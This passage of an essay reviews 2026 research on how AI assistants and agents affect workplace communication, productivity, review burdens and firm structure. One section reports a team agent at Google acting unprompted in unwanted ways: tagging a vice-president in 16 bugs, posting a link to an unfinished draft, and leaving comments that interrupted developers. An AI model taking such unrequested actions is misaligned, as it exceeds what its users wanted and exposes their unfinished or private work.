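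The January figures suggest that even this may overstate the time saved. The later drafts count short gaps between emails as email time. Someone who reads a one-minute email every ten minutes from nine until noon is therefore recorded as spending nearly three hours on email, while someone who reads the same 18 emails in one go is recorded as spending 18 minutes. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, so part of the measured saving may come from grouping. Grouping can still be valuable, because it gave regular users about four more hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes. Broken-up days seem to have greatly reduced the output of HCL's staff when they switched to working from home.

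About 18 minutes of the 1.3 hours came from evenings and other time outside regular hours. If people did the same work in less time, their output per hour rose, even though their employers got nothing extra.

### Meetings, replies and shared documents

Workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else, but it didn't reduce their meeting time. Dillon and colleagues found that meeting time fell significantly in about as many firms as it rose. Their preferred explanation is that people can reorganise their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten or cancel a meeting. Another possibility is that better meetings encourage people to hold more of them.

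Reply times are the trial's closest measure of how fast decisions are made. The average reply came 16.4 hours after an email arrived. Access to Copilot shortened that by about 11 minutes, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the January report, non-managers with Copilot replied about 44 minutes sooner after opening an email, while managers replied no faster. Quicker replies from non-managers won't help much if work is waiting for a manager.

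Shared documents offer the best sign of faster joint work. Documents with more than one author took about 12 days to complete, but about three days less when the main author used Copilot regularly. Documents with a single author took as long as before. This result comes from the minority of workers who often used Word, and it measures days from start to finish, not hours of labour. If it holds up, a count of email hours would miss this kind of gain.

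The trial has important limits. The researchers couldn't see what people wrote or measure what they produced, so a shorter email session might mean an efficient reply or a careless one. For the median worker with Copilot, only 12% of close colleagues also had it, which often meant one person. Among workers above the median, the average was 37%. At that rate, if licences were spread evenly, five colleagues in a meeting would all have Copilot less than 1% of the time. The trial therefore didn't test a firm in which everyone communicates through AI. It also used early tools, which mostly responded to requests and didn't carry out work by themselves.

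### One agent for a whole team

Companies now sell agents that join a team's chat, read its documents and act without being asked. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton et al., 2026) examines one such agent, which the researchers' colleagues at Google had built. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of them. The interviewees relied on it to summarise discussions, keep track of projects and spot connections between teams, and one called it a "lifesaver".

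The agent was fast, but it often misjudged what information meant and who needed it. It treated every file as current and quoted old notes as if they were settled policy. It left a batch of comments on documents that didn't match earlier versions, and the alerts interrupted developers the next morning. It tagged a vice-president in 16 software bugs. It also turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. When one employee said a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft.

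Some people responded by moving sensitive conversations about hiring to channels the agent couldn't read, much as sceptics expect people to do when AI reads everything. The developers had also prevented the agent from drawing on private conversations when it took part in group chats. This protected confidences, but some users wanted the agent to act on what they told it privately without revealing what they had said, as a good programme manager would.

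The study is useful because whole teams shared the agent. However, it didn't measure output, and eight of the 17 participants had used the agent for a month or less. Many of the faults look fixable, since an agent can learn which documents are out of date and which people handle bugs. It is harder for an agent to know what a colleague isn't ready to share, though one participant pointed out that engineers get this wrong too.

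AI note-takers can also make meeting records less reliable. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes workers who describe people skipping meetings because an AI will take notes, which leaves fewer people who can challenge the AI's version. Someone who searches the notes later may then find a mistake because nobody who could have caught it read them.

*Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) compared software teams' output before and after they began using AI. The teams completed 59.1% more "story points", which are scores for the size of each task, with no significant change in the number of lines of code. The increase may not reflect a real gain in output, because teams usually set the scores themselves and a point may not have meant the same thing throughout. A comparison with the teams' own past also can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. The study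 also found that people spent less of their collaborative time building things and more of it evaluating what AI had built.

### Work passed on to the reader

When one person saves time by writing with AI, a colleague can end up spending more time reading and checking the result. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In a staff survey, technical workers who used the company's two main coding agents reported saving a median of 10 hours a week. But 55% of the people who answered another question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were especially likely to receive such material. The question about hours saved covered only a person's own tools, so the 10 hours don't account for time spent on colleagues' AI-written material.

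In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft staff what counted as good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI. About 64% of those who answered said that people should at least read and check the work before sending it, and 19% objected to senders who left the checking to the reader. One person described a colleague who had AI summarise a document and then asked its author whether the summary was correct.

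Choudhuri and colleagues also cite a survey of American desk workers in which 38% had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is of little use. Recipients estimated that they lost 3.4 hours a month to it. Averaged over everyone surveyed, that is about 0.3 hours a week, a fifth of the email time that access to Copilot saved. The JetBrains figure of 1.6 hours would cancel that saving. Both time losses are people's own estimates, and neither survey shows how much time the same readers would have spent on poor work written by people.

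Some senders also spend time disguising their use of AI, which does not help the reader. One worker in *The Fabricated Front* removes filler from AI-written reports, changes words and may add a grammatical error so that colleagues know a human was involved.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out how skipping checks can look like a productivity gain. Suppose a worker looks for errors in AI-written work, and finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average. A worker who believes the AI makes errors m times less often than it really does will stop checking too soon. In the model,

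net loss = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

The worker saves κ × ln m minutes of checking, but the extra errors that get through take up κ × (m − 1) minutes. In the table, κ is 10 minutes.

| How many times too low the worker's estimate of the error rate is | Checking time saved | Cost of extra errors | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 14 minutes | 30 minutes | 16 minutes |
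| 10 | 23 minutes | 90 minutes | 67 minutes |

The more a worker trusts the AI, the faster they appear to work. In a firm, colleagues often have to deal with the errors, which gives the sender even less reason to check. In the model, better AI also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that reach colleagues. If the AI's error rate halves, a worker who knows this spends seven fewer minutes checking and lets through as many errors as before. This holds until the AI is good enough to need no checking.

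Reviewers can also become a bottleneck. A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) said development had become quicker but the team had to spend more time on review. Suppose a reviewer receives eight documents a day and spends 45 minutes on each, which fills 75% of an eight-hour day. The textbook queue formula gives an average wait of 2.25 hours per document. If AI helps writers send 20% more documents, reviewing fills 90% of the day and the average wait triples to 6.75 hours. *Queue & AI* (2026) also accounts for errors that reviewers miss and that come back as new work, and warns that national estimates based on the time saved per task can overstate the gain for this reason.

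AI is producing more text. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's internal data, reports that output from the business version of ChatGPT grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. The most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together. Some of that growth came from new customers, and people don't send colleagues everything the AI writes. In the earlier Copilot trial, workers replied to about the same number of email threads with or without the assistant, so easier writing had not yet led to more correspondence.

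AI may make messages smoother without making them more useful. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a four-week trial in early 2024 in which Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer-service agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents worked faster and customers rated them more highly, but objective measures of service quality did not improve.

The JetBrains survey also suggests a benefit that counting messages would miss. Reported time savings were largest when people said the work would otherwise have involved more colleagues. One employee, for example, fixed a bug in a system they knew nothing about, which might once have meant finding and interrupting its owner. AI can therefore reduce the effort of coordination by making some conversations unnecessary. However, these savings are self-reported, and Agarwal and colleagues found a much weaker link between AI use and output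 in the company's records. In weeks when engineers used twice as much AI as usual, they submitted only about 10% more code changes. Many people also used the agents for research and planning, which may bring benefits later or not at all.

### Flatter firms and higher productivity

Some firms have become flatter as they adopted AI. Besides Ewens and Giroud's study of American public companies, Farach cites Babina and colleagues (2023), who found that firms investing in AI came to have proportionally fewer mid-level and senior employees. Much of the AI they studied must predate today's assistants, so the finding may have little bearing on what happens when AI carries messages between people. Firms under pressure to cut costs might also buy AI and dismiss managers at the same time, even if the AI did not make the managers unnecessary.

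Removing a layer of management doesn't by itself make a firm more productive. If the firm with 4,096 front-line workers widens its spans of control from 8 to 16, it needs 312 fewer managers and saves 12,480 hours a week. But if each front-line worker then spends three more hours a week settling priorities and chasing answers, the firm loses 12,288 hours, almost all of the gain. The organisation chart wouldn't show whether AI or the staff had taken over the managers' work.

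Broader measures of firms and workers show little effect from AI so far. Dillon and colleagues cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that the widespread use of AI chatbots at work had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Productivity could still have risen, since people could produce more in the same hours without a pay rise. But in the 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives, most firms said AI had not changed their productivity.

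In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, no more than before. Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time, fees may fall and profits stay the same, even though lawyers produce more per hour.

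One simple explanation is that most people still don't use AI much at work. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use it at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. If those daily users each saved two hours a week and nobody else saved anything, the total saving would be 0.8% of all working hours, too little for most executives to notice.

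Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. This matters more for communication than for solitary work, because communication involves more than one person. If half of all employees used AI and were spread randomly across teams, only one in 64 six-person teams would consist entirely of users.

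People may also fill the time they save with more work. The blog post *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time*, by zhannahamilton, describes research at the University of California, Berkeley, that followed 200 workers at an American technology company for eight months. AI made their work more demanding, because they took on a wider range of tasks and did more of them at once. No such change appeared in the Copilot trial, perhaps because its tools could do less. Extra tasks can be valuable, but if people also work longer hours, output per person will rise by more than output per hour.

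### Whether firms need to reorganise first

Another explanation is that firms have added AI to structures designed for work without it. Bryan (2025) makes this argument in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's paper about an economy of AI agents. He uses "architecture" to mean the parts of an organisation that are hard to change, such as its habits of communication, its senior managers' skills and its informal agreements. A worker can try a chatbot without changing any of these, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers or coordinates divisions can't achieve much until the firm changes several of them.

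Bryan asks what a farmer in 1885 would have expected from electricity and the petrol engine. The obvious uses were a lamp in the kitchen and a quicker trip to market. The larger gains came from tractors and electric water pumps. These needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos, mechanics and rural power grids, so many of the benefits would still not have reached the farmer thirty years later.

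Bryan expects AI agents to run into problems inside firms even if they understand their tasks and try to do them. An agent choosing a new component for a carmaker needs information from people whose careers depend on the choice. Those people may try to influence the decision or hide how much time the new part would save. Other obstacles lie outside the firm, such as uncertainty over whether a person can be liable for a 20,000-page contract that no human could read.

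The Copilot results fit this argument fairly well, because people changed what they could change alone but not their meetings. A worker's firm also predicted Copilot use much better than their industry did. That could reflect training and management, although the study couldn't observe either. Farach cites earlier research by Bresnahan and colleagues that found larger productivity gains from information technology when firms also reorganised.

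The argument that weak results mean firms haven't reorganised enough is also convenient for companies that sell AI. Microsoft (2026) says that most organisations are failing to keep up with what their people can now do, which blames its customers for disappointing results. And if every weak result is explained this way, no evidence could count against the argument.

The comparison with tractors probably exaggerates how long better internal communication should take to show results. A firm can cancel its weekly status meeting, change who approves a purchase or let an AI assistant answer routine questions without needing silos, railway lines or new laws. If those changes produce large gains, some firms should show them within a few years, well before AI agents are signing contracts with outsiders.

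A fair test would have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of reorganising. In a hypothetical example, a company randomly divides 40 similar branches into four groups of ten and measures output per hour.

| | Old structure | New structure |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 103 |
| With AI | 102 | 115 |

From a baseline of 100, AI alone adds 2 points and reorganising alone adds 3, but the two together add 15, so 10 points come from combining them. A result like this follows from Bryan's argument. If the branches with both changes reached only about 105, firms would have no extra gain from the combination to wait for. If the new structure reached 113 without AI, most of the gain would come from the reorganisation, which the firm could have carried out years ago. Block's reorganisation does not provide this comparison.

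The test would need to give AI to everyone in a branch and run long enough for people to change their habits. It should also record how long decisions take and how much time people spend checking one another's AI-written work. If, after two or three years, branches that had both reorganised and adopted good AI tools did no better than branches that had done only one of these, the case that AI will bring large gains once organisations restructure would be very weak.
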